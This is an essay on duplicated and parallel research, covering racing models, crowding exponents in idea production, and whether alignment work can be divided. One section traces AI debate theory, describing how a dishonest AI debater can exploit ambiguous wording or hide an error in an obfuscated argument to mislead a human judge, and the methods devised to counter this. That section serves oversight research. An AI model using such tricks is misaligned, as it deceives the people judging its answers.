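The tenth team to take up a popular problem adds little to the chance that anyone solves it, but it may be as likely as any of the other nine to finish first. If the reward goes to whoever finishes first, joining can be worthwhile for that team even when everyone else gains almost nothing from its work.

### Four teams are best, but eight enter

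Suppose a working lie detector is worth 1 to the world, and whoever builds it first receives all of it. Each team that tries spends 0.1 and has a 20% chance of success, independently of the others. If several teams succeed, each is equally likely to be first. With n teams, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8^n, so each team expects to receive (1 − 0.8^n)/n. The n-th team adds only 0.2 × 0.8^(n−1) to the chance of success.

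| Teams | Chance of a detector | Added by the last team | Expected by each team | Total gain after costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 20% | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 49% | 0.128 | 0.163 | 0.188 |
| 4 | 59% | 0.102 | 0.148 | 0.190 |
| 5 | 67% | 0.082 | 0.134 | 0.172 |
| 8 | 83% | 0.042 | 0.104 | 0.032 |
| 9 | 87% | 0.034 | 0.096 | −0.034 |

The fourth team adds slightly more value than it costs and the fifth adds less, so four is the best number. But a fifth team would expect to receive 0.134 at a cost of 0.1, and teams have a reason to enter until there are eight. The eighth expects 0.104, of which only 0.042 is new value. The other 0.062 comes out of the first seven teams' expected returns. The extra four teams make a detector more likely, but their cost uses up most of the net gain that four teams would have produced.

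A smaller prize would help in this example. A prize of 0.7 would attract exactly four teams, but at 0.5 a single team would only break even and a second would lose money. Inventors often receive much less than the full value of their work. *On the Direction of Innovation* (Hopenhayn and Squintani, 2021) cites an estimate that innovations return about twice as much to society as to the innovators. A field can therefore have too few researchers overall but too many on its best-rewarded problems.

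Finishing early has a value that the example ignores. Loury (1979), in *Market Structure And Innovation*, included it by letting companies pay for a higher rate of discovery, with an earlier discovery worth more. He found that too many companies enter the race and that each spends too much. In a simple version, n teams each make the discovery at an average rate of h per year, and the interest rate is r. A prize of 1 is then worth

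nh/(nh + r)

today. If h is 0.1, r is 0.05 and each team again costs 0.1, two teams are best and nine enter.

### Why rivals choose similar methods

Competition can also affect which methods teams choose. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987) studied this in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* by fixing the number of teams at two, which set aside the problem of entry that Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz had examined in 1980. They start from the fact that society cares whether a problem is solved, while each team also cares who solves it.

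Suppose two teams compete for a prize, which they split equally if both succeed. A popular method has a 40% chance of working and an unusual one has a 20% chance, independently. If both teams use the popular method, they succeed or fail together, so each expects 20% of the prize. If one switches to the unusual method, the chance of at least one success rises from 40% to 52%. But the team that switches expects only 16% of the prize, while its rival expects 36%, so neither wants to switch.

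Dasgupta and Maskin reached the same conclusion in a more general model, in which unusual projects cost more or are less likely to work. They inferred that academics "work on projects which are far too similar", though they called this inference tentative and had no data on real projects.

The result holds only if the unusual method has some disadvantage. If both methods had a 40% chance of success, a team that switched to the unusual one would expect 32% of the prize instead of 20%, so the teams would choose different methods on their own. This fits the finding in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development* (Bhattacharya and Mookherjee, 1986) that neither firms nor society care about similarity between projects for its own sake.

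More intense competition can even reduce duplication. *The road not taken*, a theoretical article on company research, finds that it also increases the variety of projects. A merger reduces both duplication and variety. This effect of competition may arise because fierce competitors earn little from a success they share. If two companies with the same product would cut prices until neither made a profit, using the popular method together would be worth nothing to them, while switching to the unusual one would be worth 12% of the prize. Hill and Stein found that scientists who lose a race still receive citations, so scientists face less pressure to be different.

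### Crowding into the most rewarding problems

Even with a fixed number of researchers, competition can put too many of them on the same problems. Hopenhayn and Squintani give an example with two researchers and two problems, one worth 3 and the other worth 1. A problem has a 3/8 chance of being solved within a year if one researcher works on it and a 1/2 chance if both do. After a year, both can move to whatever remains unsolved.

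If both researchers start on the more valuable problem, the expected total value over two years is 2.50, compared with 2.55 if they start on different problems. But a researcher whose colleague has chosen the more valuable problem expects 1.25 from joining and only 0.90 from taking the other one, so both choose the more valuable problem. Starting on different problems is better for society because a valuable problem that stays open this year can still be solved next year, but a researcher who leaves it open gets only part of that benefit.

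The difference is small here, but Hopenhayn and Squintani found larger ones in a model with many problems. When researchers had to stay with the problem they chose, the best allocation produced up to about 20% more value than the competitive one. Losses could be much greater when researchers moved on after each discovery. These are rough calculations from assumed distributions of value, so they don't measure the loss in any real field.

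In this model, a problem's ease, as well as its importance, can attract too many researchers. Patents don't correct this, because they give inventors rights to solutions, not to open problems. The paper suggests subsidising less rewarding areas instead.

### The case for rewarding whoever is first

Philosophers of science have defended competition for credit as a way to get researchers to try different methods. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule and agree that X-ray photographs are more likely to reveal it than guesswork with models. Each chemist sensibly chooses the X-ray method, and in Kitcher's example they still haven't found the structure.

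Suppose the X-ray method would succeed with probability p₁ if it had unlimited workers, and model-building with probability p₂. Kitcher assumes that at most one of them works, and that n workers have a chance of p(1 − e^(−kn)), where k measures how quickly extra workers help. With N workers in total, the best number to put on the X-ray method is

n = N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k)

as long as this is less than N. With 20 chemists, chances of 60% and 30%, and k = 0.2, the best split is 12 and 8, which gives a 78.5% chance of success. If all 20 use the X-ray method, the chance is only 59%.

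Now suppose the chemists want credit, which those using the successful method share equally. Some will leave the crowded method, because a less promising one with fewer people offers each of them a better expected share. They settle with 15 on the better method and 5 on the other, which gives a 76% chance of success. Competition for credit therefore recovers most of what the chemists lost by all choosing the better method, although three too many still use it. The result is worse in the eight-team example mainly because new teams can enter at a cost, while Kitcher's chemists are already working on the problem.

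Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, argued that science benefits from the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit to whoever succeeds first. He showed that the rule allocates researchers efficiently when later successes add little benefit. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, explains that it draws more researchers to the most promising projects than a scheme that rewards every project for its expected contribution would.

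The argument also requires researchers to know how many others work on each project and how its chances would change if one more joined. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, point out that Kitcher and Strevens assume both. They tested the first assumption by simulating 500 researchers who chose between an easy project and an equally valuable but harder one that needed more people.

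When all the simulated researchers could see one another's choices, most worked on the harder project, which was the right allocation for a group that large. Muldoon and Weisberg then limited how many others each researcher could see. When researchers could see only about a third of the others, most chose the easy project. When they could see less than about an eighth, nobody worked on the hard one. A researcher who sees only a few colleagues underestimates how crowded the easy project is. The simulation rewarded researchers for their own marginal contribution, so poor information can cause crowding even when rewards are well designed.

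Strevens later examined such failures himself in *Herding and the quest for credit* (2013). Romero objects that a second success often does matter, because many published findings are wrong. He cites a project that repeated only about 39% of a set of psychology findings, and the company Amgen, which repeated only 11% of 53 landmark cancer studies. If the first team has already received the credit, nobody has much reason to check its result. The priority rule can therefore lead too many teams to race for the same discovery and too few to repeat it deliberately.

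### Racing and the quality of results

Racing can also make the first result worse. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) returned to the Protein Data Bank, which includes scores for how well each structure fits the experimental data. They estimated how promising each protein had looked beforehand by predicting its citations from facts such as its type and the number of earlier papers about it. They then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this ranking with those at the 10th.

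The promising proteins were 4 percentage points, or about 60%, more likely to be in a race. Scientists finished their structures more than two months faster, but the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. Adjusting for complexity, in case promising proteins are harder to work on, made little difference. The link between promise and lower quality was also weaker among publicly funded structural-genomics groups, whose job is to cover many kinds of protein and who care less about being first. In a survey experiment across several sciences, researchers told to imagine more competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

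Later teams made up most of the lost quality, usually by running a new experiment. Hill and Stein estimate that these improvements have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. It would have been cheaper for the first team to work more slowly. Racing therefore causes more duplication after the race is over, because someone has to redo the work properly.

### What reduces duplication

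Among ways to reduce duplication, earlier disclosure has the best evidence. *Early Disclosure of Invention and Reduced Duplication* (Lück, Balsmeier and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of the US patent office's move to earlier publication in 2000 by counting how often examiners later rejected claims because an earlier patent already covered them. It compared patents filed just before and after the change, US and European applications for the same inventions, and US patents with and without foreign applications. The estimated fall in duplicated claims ranged from 2.9% to 14.3%.

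About 15% of applicants who filed only in the United States chose to keep their applications secret. Their patents showed no significant change, which supports the view that disclosure caused the fall in duplicated claims. Duplicated research may have fallen less than duplicated claims, since some inventors could have done the same work as before and then left out claims they knew would fail. Lück and colleagues also saw no drop in research spending, so companies that avoided duplication may have spent the money on something else.

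Companies may not disclose voluntarily, even if they would all benefit from everyone doing so. Lück and colleagues compare this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by not disclosing, whatever the others do. A company that discloses alone helps its rivals and learns nothing in return, so a rule that applies to all of them can work when voluntary disclosure doesn't.

Publishing failures could save more in some fields, because a patent or paper reveals only what worked. Suppose exactly one of five methods works, and teams arrive one after another and choose at random. They need five attempts on average if they never hear about failures, but only three if each team publishes its failure. The saving is smaller when a test can fail because a team carried it out badly, since the field may then abandon a good method. Kitcher thinks geology was better off because a few geologists,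 including Alexander du Toit, kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, when physical arguments seemed to rule it out.

A registry of current projects would show what other teams are working on earlier than publication does, and would help most with the mistakes in Muldoon and Weisberg's simulation. It wouldn't solve the entry problem. In the lie-detector example, a fifth team can see the other four and still expects to gain by joining. Preventing that takes a change in rewards, or a shared agenda under which funders support four teams and pay the next one to work on something else.

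Some journals offer "scoop protection", which lets scientists publish a finding that matches one already in print. *eLife* and the PLoS journals do this, according to *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*. The policy gives teams less reason to hurry, which could improve the quality of their work. But it could also increase duplication, because teams that expect credit for a second discovery have less reason to avoid a crowded problem.

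### Duplication among alignment teams

Alignment research has several of the conditions that lead to duplication. Many of its researchers work at competing companies, which may keep a result private because publishing it would reveal how they train their models or help people carry out an attack. Failed experiments are even less likely to become public. Outside teams then can't tell whether a question is still open.

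Alignment teams can finish similar work within weeks of each other, as two did with sparse autoencoders in 2023. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to ideas a person can recognise. Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues posted *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* on 15 September 2023. Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which used the same basic method, 19 days later, on 4 October. Lee Sharkey and two colleagues had published early results with the method in December 2022, so the two teams had a common starting point.

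The overlap was only partial. Cunningham and colleagues studied small public models with several layers, while Anthropic studied its own one-layer model in much more detail. Both teams found readable features, and because their models differed, this was useful evidence that the method worked. In March 2025 a Google DeepMind team published disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders for practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests, and said it would make the method a lower priority. Other teams could then avoid repeating those tests, or check whether a better version of the method would pass them.

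Funders can cause duplication without any competition. Suppose two funders each decide that the lie-detector problem deserves four teams, and neither can see the other's grants. Together they pay for eight. The extra four teams add 0.24 to the chance of success and cost 0.4, although each funder made the best choice given what it knew. A public list of grants prevents this only if one funder's grant is listed before the other funder decides.

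None of this establishes how much alignment research is duplicated. Arb Research's review shows which people and organisations work on the same agenda, but two groups on one agenda may be running entirely different experiments. Published papers also leave out projects that teams abandoned after someone else finished, and anything a company did privately. There seems to be no estimate of how much of this unpublished work exists. Hill and Stein were able to count protein races because deposit records are dated. Alignment teams could make a similar count possible by recording their projects and start dates in a confidential register that opens a year or two later.

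## Measuring how progress rises with the number of researchers

Duplicated projects account for only part of what an agenda loses when more people join it. Economists who study growth usually combine this loss with the losses from coordination and waiting in a single number, the exponent λ (lambda) in a formula called the idea production function:

rate of progress = θ × R^λ × A^φ

R is the number of researchers, A is the stock of existing knowledge, and θ is a constant. The crowding exponent λ measures how progress changes when more people work at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If λ is below 1, they make less than twice as much, which economists call "stepping on toes". λ could also be above 1 if researchers help each other more than they get in each other's way.

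The exponent φ (phi) describes how existing knowledge affects the search for more. Past results provide tools and concepts, which raises φ, but they also leave fewer easy discoveries to make, which lowers it. When φ is negative, the second effect outweighs the first.

| λ | Progress with 2 times the researchers | With 100 times | Researchers needed for 10 times the progress |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
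| 0.25 | 1.2 times | 3.2 times | 10,000 times as many |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 10 times | 100 times as many |
| 0.75 | 1.7 times | 32 times | 22 times as many |
| 1 | 2 times | 100 times | 10 times as many |

The exact value of λ makes a modest difference when the number of researchers rises slightly, but a very large one for the increases that automated researchers might bring.

### Where the usual value comes from

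Romer's 1990 model of growth set both exponents to 1, so a constant number of researchers would improve technology by a constant percentage each year, and more researchers would improve it by a larger percentage. Charles Jones objected in 1995 that the United States had employed more and more researchers over the twentieth century while its economy kept growing at about 2% a year (recounted in Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira, *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas*, 2024). He concluded that φ must be below 1, and most economists now start from his version of the formula.

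MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that Jones and John Williams later provided some evidence that λ is above 0.5. In their study of declining research productivity, Bloom and colleagues set λ to 1 in one calculation and to 0.75 in another. They assumed the value of 0.75, rather than measuring it, to check whether their conclusion about depletion still held with some crowding.

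The same number appears in forecasts of AI progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse use it to estimate how much research effort would produce a century's worth of technological progress in ten years. Reaching ten times the usual rate of progress takes an immediate 22-fold increase in effort. Depletion would then slow progress unless effort kept growing by about 40% a year, so effort has to rise about 600-fold in total over the decade. In their conservative scenario, effort rises 10-million-fold in the ten years after AI systems match human researchers, and the formula then gives more than 300 years' worth of progress.

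Newer models keep the same structure. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI systems that do AI research, with a constant λ for the research they produce. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that growth becomes explosive if better technology and higher output feed back into research strongly enough to overcome diminishing returns. In one of their simulations, fully automating software research and automating 5% of the work in other sectors makes growth become infinite within six years.

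### What the published estimates say

Most estimates of λ are well below 0.75. *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020) combined the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2. At that value, a hundred times as many researchers would make only 2.5 times as much progress, compared with 32 times in the forecasts, which use 0.75.

The estimates vary a good deal with method. They tend to be higher when a study counts research workers, accounts for links between countries, or uses statistical techniques meant to separate the effect of research on progress from the effect of progress on research. They tend to be lower when the sample contains only rich countries. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that whether researchers publish an estimate depends partly on its result.

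An average of 0.2 may exaggerate crowding, because errors in measuring research effort usually push the estimate towards zero. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) gives the example of a study that measures effort by patent filings. If a change in the law doubles filings, measured effort doubles while actual effort and the rate of progress stay the same, so extra effort would appear to achieve almost nothing.

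Most studies of individual projects give exponents between 0.2 and 0.75. Gote and colleagues found that doubling an open-source team raises its output by 40 to 56%, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.49 to 0.64. Some studies of industrial research found that halving a project's duration doubles its cost, which implies an exponent of 0.5. These studies measured commits and project schedules rather than discoveries, so they are only a rough check on the economists' estimates.

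### Why the same history fits any exponent

The main difficulty is that researchers and knowledge have grown together. Let β stand for 1 − φ. Dividing the idea production function by A gives the percentage growth rate of knowledge, θ × R^λ × A^(−β). For this to stay constant while the number of researchers grows at a rate g_R and knowledge at a rate g_A, the two exponents must satisfy

λ × g_R = β × g_A

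The growth rates therefore determine the ratio of λ to β, but not either value separately. MacAskill and Moorhouse use round growth rates of 4% a year for researchers and 1.25% for technology, which makes β 3.2 times as large as λ. Strong depletion with no crowding and mild depletion with severe crowding fit this history equally well.

Suppose the number of researchers suddenly rises a hundredfold and then goes on growing by 4% a year. The idea production function gives these results:

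| λ | β that fits the same history | Immediate rise in the rate of progress | Years until technology is twice as advanced as it would have been |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3.2 | 100 times | 2 |
| 0.75 | 2.4 | 32 times | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 10 times | 13 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 | 3.2 times | 42 |

In every row, technology ends up about 4.2 times as advanced as it would have been without the extra researchers. We can therefore use steady past growth to estimate how much a permanent increase in researchers would eventually achieve. But the wait, which matters to anyone with a deadline, could still be anywhere from 2 to 42 years.

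Uneven growth could in principle separate the two exponents. If a country suddenly doubled its researchers, knowledge would hardly change in the first year, so any jump in progress would reflect λ. In practice, the records are short and noisy. Erdil and colleagues tried several statistical methods on US productivity, computer chess and other software. They report that often no measure of research effort predicts progress significantly better than assuming that λ is zero, which would mean that the number of researchers makes no difference. Hardly anyone believes that, so the result probably reflects the limits of the data more than how research works.

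Their chess example shows how hard it is even to count the researchers. Between 2013 and 2024, Stockfish, an open-source chess program, needed less and less computing power to play at a given strength. One could count only the people working on leading chess programs, or everyone in the world working on programs that play games. In a young field the narrow count usually grows much faster, so it gives a lower λ for the same progress. Stockfish also improved abruptly in 2020, when its developers adopted neural networks, and a count of chess programmers leaves out most of the people who developed that technology.

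Economists disagree about depletion too. Bloom and colleagues' figures for the whole US economy imply a φ of −2.1, so that each doubling of knowledge makes new knowledge more than four times as hard to produce. According to Almeida and colleagues, Klüppel and Knott (2023) measured research productivity more directly and put φ between 1.02 and 1.24, which would mean no depletion. Klüppel and Knott did find crowding among researchers. Depletion and crowding can each explain why more research has not brought faster growth, so a study that finds less of one will tend to find more of the other.

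### Less able entrants and shared equipment

Even a precise estimate of λ from past data could mislead, because the average ability of researchers also changes as a field grows. People with the most talent for research tend to become researchers first, so later entrants are less able on average. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite Ekerdt and Wu (2024), who attribute about half of the apparent stepping-on-toes effect to this. If the apparent λ is 0.75, halving its shortfall from 1 gives 0.875, and a hundred times as many equally able researchers would then make about 56 times as much progress instead of 32.

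This correction matters for AI systems because the thousandth copy of a model is as able as the first. MacAskill and Moorhouse infer that λ would be closer to 1 for AI researchers than for human ones. That follows if nothing else changes, but copies of one model may repeat each other's work more often than people with different training do, which would lower λ.

Equipment can bias the estimate in the other direction. As a field adds researchers, it usually adds computers and laboratory instruments too. A study that counts only researchers will attribute to them progress that came partly from the equipment. Its estimate of λ will therefore be too high for a laboratory that adds researchers but no equipment.

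National data also don't show what happens inside a single agenda. When a country doubles its number of researchers, many of the new ones can start on questions nobody was studying. Researchers who join an existing agenda have to share the same questions and wait for the same results. A national estimate could therefore be much too optimistic for a lie-detection project, even if it were right for the country.

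### Why a constant exponent may fail

By Amdahl's law, which is the pessimistic case, n researchers need 6 + 54/n years to finish the lie-detection agenda. We can calculate from this how strongly the speed of the project responds to a small increase in staff. The answer is an exponent of

9/(9 + n)

which is 0.75 with 3 researchers, 0.5 with 9 and 0.2 with 36. Nearly the whole range of published estimates appears within one small agenda, and nothing about the work has changed except the number of people doing it.

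Somebody who measured the exponent when the project had three researchers would get 0.75. If they applied that value to 300 researchers, they would predict that the project takes 9 months instead of 24 years, but it would actually take just under 6.2 years.

Forecasts of AI progress extrapolate much further than that. MacAskill and Moorhouse report that the effective number of researchers in the world has grown about 20-fold since 1930, while in their conservative scenario, research effort grows 10-million-fold in a decade. Trammell objects that a constant exponent lets technology advance at any speed, given enough researchers. If λ is 0.75, for example, about two million times as many researchers would make a year's progress every ten minutes. He proposes instead that today's tools limit how much research effort can be useful at once, and that better tools raise that limit.

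In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss a related alternative, which they credit to Trammell. Researchers might take up the easily divided tasks first, so that each further increase in their number helps less. The rate of progress would then rise with the logarithm of the number of researchers. Even if this formula and the one with an exponent of 0.75 give the same result for a small increase today, they give very different results for large increases.

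| Increase in researchers | Rate of progress, constant exponent | Rate of progress, logarithm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.2 times | 1.15 times | 1.14 times |
| 2 times | 1.7 times | 1.5 times |
| 100 times | 32 times | 4.5 times |
| 10 million times | 178,000 times | 13 times |

It would be hard to tell a prediction of 1.15 from one of 1.14 by studying ordinary growth in a field, but for a 10-million-fold increase in the number of researchers, the predictions differ by a factor of more than 13,000. The constant exponent summarizes small changes reasonably well, but there is little reason to trust it for an increase this large.

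MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that, assuming a logarithmic relationship, a century of progress in ten years "no longer seems clear", especially once depletion is included. They still expect it, partly because average progress doesn't depend on the slowest fields. Mathematics and computer science could advance enough to make up for physics experiments that take years. AI researchers could also put far more thought into choosing which experiments to run. The argument about averages is much weaker for a single agenda, because a project that needs a working lie detector can't use a breakthrough in number theory instead.

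### What a clean test would hold fixed

A direct test would give groups of different sizes the same problem and the same amount of time, then compare how far each one got. Trammell suggests doing this with increasingly large populations of AI agents and a well-defined task, such as improving the efficiency of NanoGPT, a small program for training language models.

Comparing groups over equal time mixes some depletion into the result, as in the comparison of ten teams with one team over a single year. Measuring how long each group takes to reach the same target avoids this. All the groups then start and finish with the same knowledge, so in the idea production function the time they need is proportional to n^(−λ), whatever the value of φ. If 10 agents take 30 days and 100 agents take 10 days, λ is about 0.48. If 1,000 agents then take 7 days, λ is only about 0.15 between 100 and 1,000 agents,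 so a single constant won't describe the results.

The experimenters would have to keep the agents' ability and tools the same and decide how to allocate computing power. If every group shares the same fixed amount, the test measures what extra agents add on their own, and large groups may spend much of their time waiting for chips. If each agent gets its own share, the test measures what happens when a laboratory adds agents and computing power together. A company needs the first result to decide whether to run more agents on the chips it already has, and the second to decide whether to build another data center.

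People are poor subjects for such a test, because a team that has solved a problem will remember the answer if it tries again. Experimenters can restart AI agents from the same state as often as they like and average out luck across the runs. They would still need to repeat the test on different kinds of problem. Improving NanoGPT involves many small changes that agents can try separately, so the exponent could be much lower for an agenda in which most experiments depend on the result of the one before.

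## Which alignment work can be divided and which cannot

Some alignment researchers think the hardest part of their field is work in which each result depends on the one before. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the theory of AI alignment, argued this in 2022 with a toy model. In the model, aligning an AI system as capable as a person takes 1,000 researcher-years. Of these, 900 can be divided into tasks that each take one person five years. The other 100 consist of four tasks that take 25 years each, and adding people can't speed them up.

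Forty people could finish all of this in 25 years, and four thousand people would need just as long. Four of the forty would work on the long pieces, and the other 36 would each complete five of the short ones.

Soares was answering researchers who admitted their work made AI systems more capable but thought it helped alignment more. In his model, if human-level AI is 26 years away, bringing it two years closer is fatal, even if the same research completes all 900 years of divisible work. He made up the numbers as an illustration, and no one seems to have measured how much alignment research has to happen in series.

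His rule of thumb is that work is easier to divide the closer it is to observing how existing systems behave. Thousands of people can study a model at the same time. Work that needs new concepts is harder to divide. In the worst case, he thinks, a new generation has to grow up with a half-right theory before anyone understands the problem well enough to replace the theory. He sees this pattern in the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics.

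In 2023 Soares added that he thinks leading alignment researchers don't "stack". Researchers stack if a team four times as large finishes in about a quarter of the time. Anyone with the talent to choose a promising direction tends to choose a new one, so adding such people doesn't speed up the others' work. If every direction takes 30 years, starting more of them doesn't bring a solution any closer. Soares guessed that assistants and a few like-minded collaborators might double one such researcher's speed. He had tried several ways of getting leading researchers to pursue the same direction, and all of them failed.

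### Objections and replies

Soares's conclusion depends on the claims that alignment needs concepts nobody has yet, that these take decades to develop, that a second researcher rarely speeds up the first, and that only a handful of years will remain once there are advanced systems to study. Readers disputed most of these claims when he published them.

Some readers doubted that alignment needs a complete theory. They thought engineers might develop a practical craft that works for systems about as capable as people, then use those systems to work out how to align stronger ones. The craft would have to stay ahead of the systems' abilities, which would probably require companies to agree not to build anything they couldn't yet align. Another reader thought Soares's standard made sense for reaching utopia but was too strict for avoiding catastrophe. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Soares, replied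 that avoiding catastrophe was the goal, and quoted the view that current methods can't offer even a modest chance of achieving it. He added that theorists aren't trying to prove that a system is aligned, because alignment isn't something anyone could prove. This is mostly a disagreement about how hard alignment is, and evidence about parallel work can't settle it.

One commenter noticed that Soares's examples, such as Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry, all came from mathematics and theoretical physics. Engineering work is usually much easier to divide, as wartime projects show. Bensinger answered that the examples were no coincidence, because nobody knew even in principle how to align an advanced system. He expects that once somebody does, an enormous number of engineers could help.

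Whether work on a problem can be divided probably depends more on the stage the problem has reached than on whether it belongs to mathematics or engineering. Many of OpenAI's agents could work on the Navier–Stokes problem at once because mathematicians had already stated exactly what would count as a solution. Soares worries about the earlier stage, when nobody can write the problem down.

Others thought that separate directions are useful because some may need much less than 30 years. Suppose each direction independently takes between 10 and 50 years, with every length equally likely. A single direction then takes 30 years on average. With n directions, the expected number of years until the first one succeeds is

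10 + 40/(n + 1)

which is 18 years for four directions and 14 for nine. But it never falls below 10 years, and one commenter who favoured many bets conceded that Soares's point survives if every direction has some minimum length. Soares agreed that researchers should explore widely before concentrating on the best directions, though he worried that his more pessimistic model was closer to the truth.

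It may also be hard to tell in advance which work is serial. One reader pointed out that people often learn where to direct their effort from the results of divisible work, so putting serial work first is less valuable than it looks when nobody can reliably identify it.

An older version of the argument compares alignment with AI research as a whole. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded Soares's institute, argued that faster economic growth was probably bad for the world. According to *economic growth and parallelization of work*, he reasoned that safety work depends more than other AI research on insights that build on one another, so it would fall behind if everything sped up. He put the odds that safety work has this disadvantage at between two and four to one, and considered this claim the main weak point in his case.

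Paul Christiano appears to have rejected the comparison in an interview with *80,000 Hours*. If he is right, Yudkowsky's reason for preferring slow growth no longer holds. Soares's toy model doesn't depend on the comparison, because a 25-year task can't be finished in 24 years, however well other AI research divides. But AI research also has a critical path, and one commenter suggested that research off this path hardly brings human-level AI closer. If so, such research would do little of the harm that Soares warned about.

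### Debate theory, one result at a time

The theory of AI debate is conceptual work that was published in dated steps, so we can check how much each step depended on earlier ones. Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018. One AI system answers a question and breaks its argument into smaller claims, and a rival chooses a claim to challenge. They repeat this until the remaining disagreement is small enough for a person to judge. Irving and his co-authors proved that debate can settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if the calculation takes extremely long. In their proof, they assumed that both debaters had unlimited computing power.

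In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on trying debate with human debaters and judges. They fixed a series of problems. For example, dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous wording, so Barnes and Christiano added cross-examination, which lets a debater question a separate copy of the opponent about what an earlier statement meant. They then found a problem they couldn't fix, the obfuscated argument, in which both debaters know there is an error somewhere but neither can find it.

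Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose prime factors nobody has found. A dishonest debater claims that it has no prime factor below some number X and none above it. At least one claim is false, but the honest debater would have to factor the number to know which. A judge could probably learn to reject this particular trick, but Barnes and Christiano thought that, for every physics question they had studied, a dishonest debater could construct similar arguments that were much harder to recognise.

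*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) removed the assumption of unlimited computing power. In its version of debate, the honest debater can win with a feasible amount of computation, and the judge needs only a fixed number of human judgements however long the task is. This requires the debaters to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check. They can no longer break a hard claim into parts and examine just one, so the method handles fewer problems.

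Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, found a way to break claims down again. One debater, Alice, divides her claim into parts. The other, Bob, estimates how likely each part is to be true, without having to find a flaw. Alice then has to choose a part and argue that his estimate is too high or too low. She can't reliably do this if she has hidden an error so well that she can't find it herself. But Bob can also defeat a correct argument if small changes in the probabilities of its parts would overturn it, so Alice needs an argument that is stable under such changes.

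The first version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the July 2026 version lists them as co-authors. In October the three and Jonah Brown-Cohen published a simpler method that works for the same problems. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) showed that stability is equivalent to fractional block sensitivity, a quantity complexity theorists already used.

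Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If Alice says that 66 do, and the claim is false, she must be lying about at least 17 of them. Bob has a better than one-in-four chance of catching her by checking one of the 66 at random. If she says that 50 do, she may be lying about only one, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. The new rules let Bob win by showing that an argument is this fragile.

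The saving multiplies when each claim is itself divided into claims. If every claim splits into 99, three levels of splitting produce about 970,000 claims at the bottom. If Bob has a 1 in 4 chance of choosing a false claim at each level, he has a 1 in 64 chance of reaching a false one at the bottom in a single attempt.

The new method guarantees honest results for each question, while the 2025 method guaranteed them only on average. Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only supplies answers. All earlier theory of debate had made this assumption, so they think the next advance has to drop it.

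### Whether the order was necessary

Some of these steps depended on earlier ones. The 2025 method addresses the obfuscated-arguments problem, and nobody could have looked for the best possible method for stable arguments before someone had defined stability.

Other steps could probably have come sooner. The assumption of unlimited computing power was already explicit in 2018, and the method that inspired the 2023 paper dates from 2015 or earlier. Irving and others had warned, years before the 2020 experiments, that the best play in a debate might be too hard to compute. The experiments' new finding was that dishonest debaters can often create this problem in ordinary language. The experiments also support the objection that it is hard to tell which work is serial. Barnes and Christiano ran many human debates, work that is easy to divide, and found the question that theorists then spent years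 on.

The eight years from the first proposal to the latest result therefore don't measure the longest chain. Few people worked on the theory for most of that time, and the same names appear on several of the papers. More people might have closed some of the gaps.

Several groups worked on debate theory at the same time in 2026. In February, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) asked in *Debate is efficient with your time* how much of a debate the judge has to read. They used the 2018 model and cross-examination, so they didn't need the 2025 result. For a computation of s simple logical operations, the judge has to read at most log₂(s) + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for about a million operations.

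In July, *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) showed how to do without a second debater when a small share of wrong human answers doesn't change a computation's result. Li and colleagues later identified this condition as a special case of their own condition, so the two groups had partly converged. In September, a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute produced *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026).

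This history counts against a strong version of the claim that alignment researchers can't add to one another's work. Chen, Li and Xun joined an existing line of work, then corrected and extended it within about a year. But they arrived after Irving and his co-authors had turned a loose idea about honest argument into a precise question in complexity theory, the newcomers' own field.

### Ten failures at once

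Researchers can divide alignment work much further when they already have good tests. In an August 2026 study at Anthropic, Chen and colleagues chose ten alignment failures and assigned five automated researchers to each. None of the ten groups needed another group's results.

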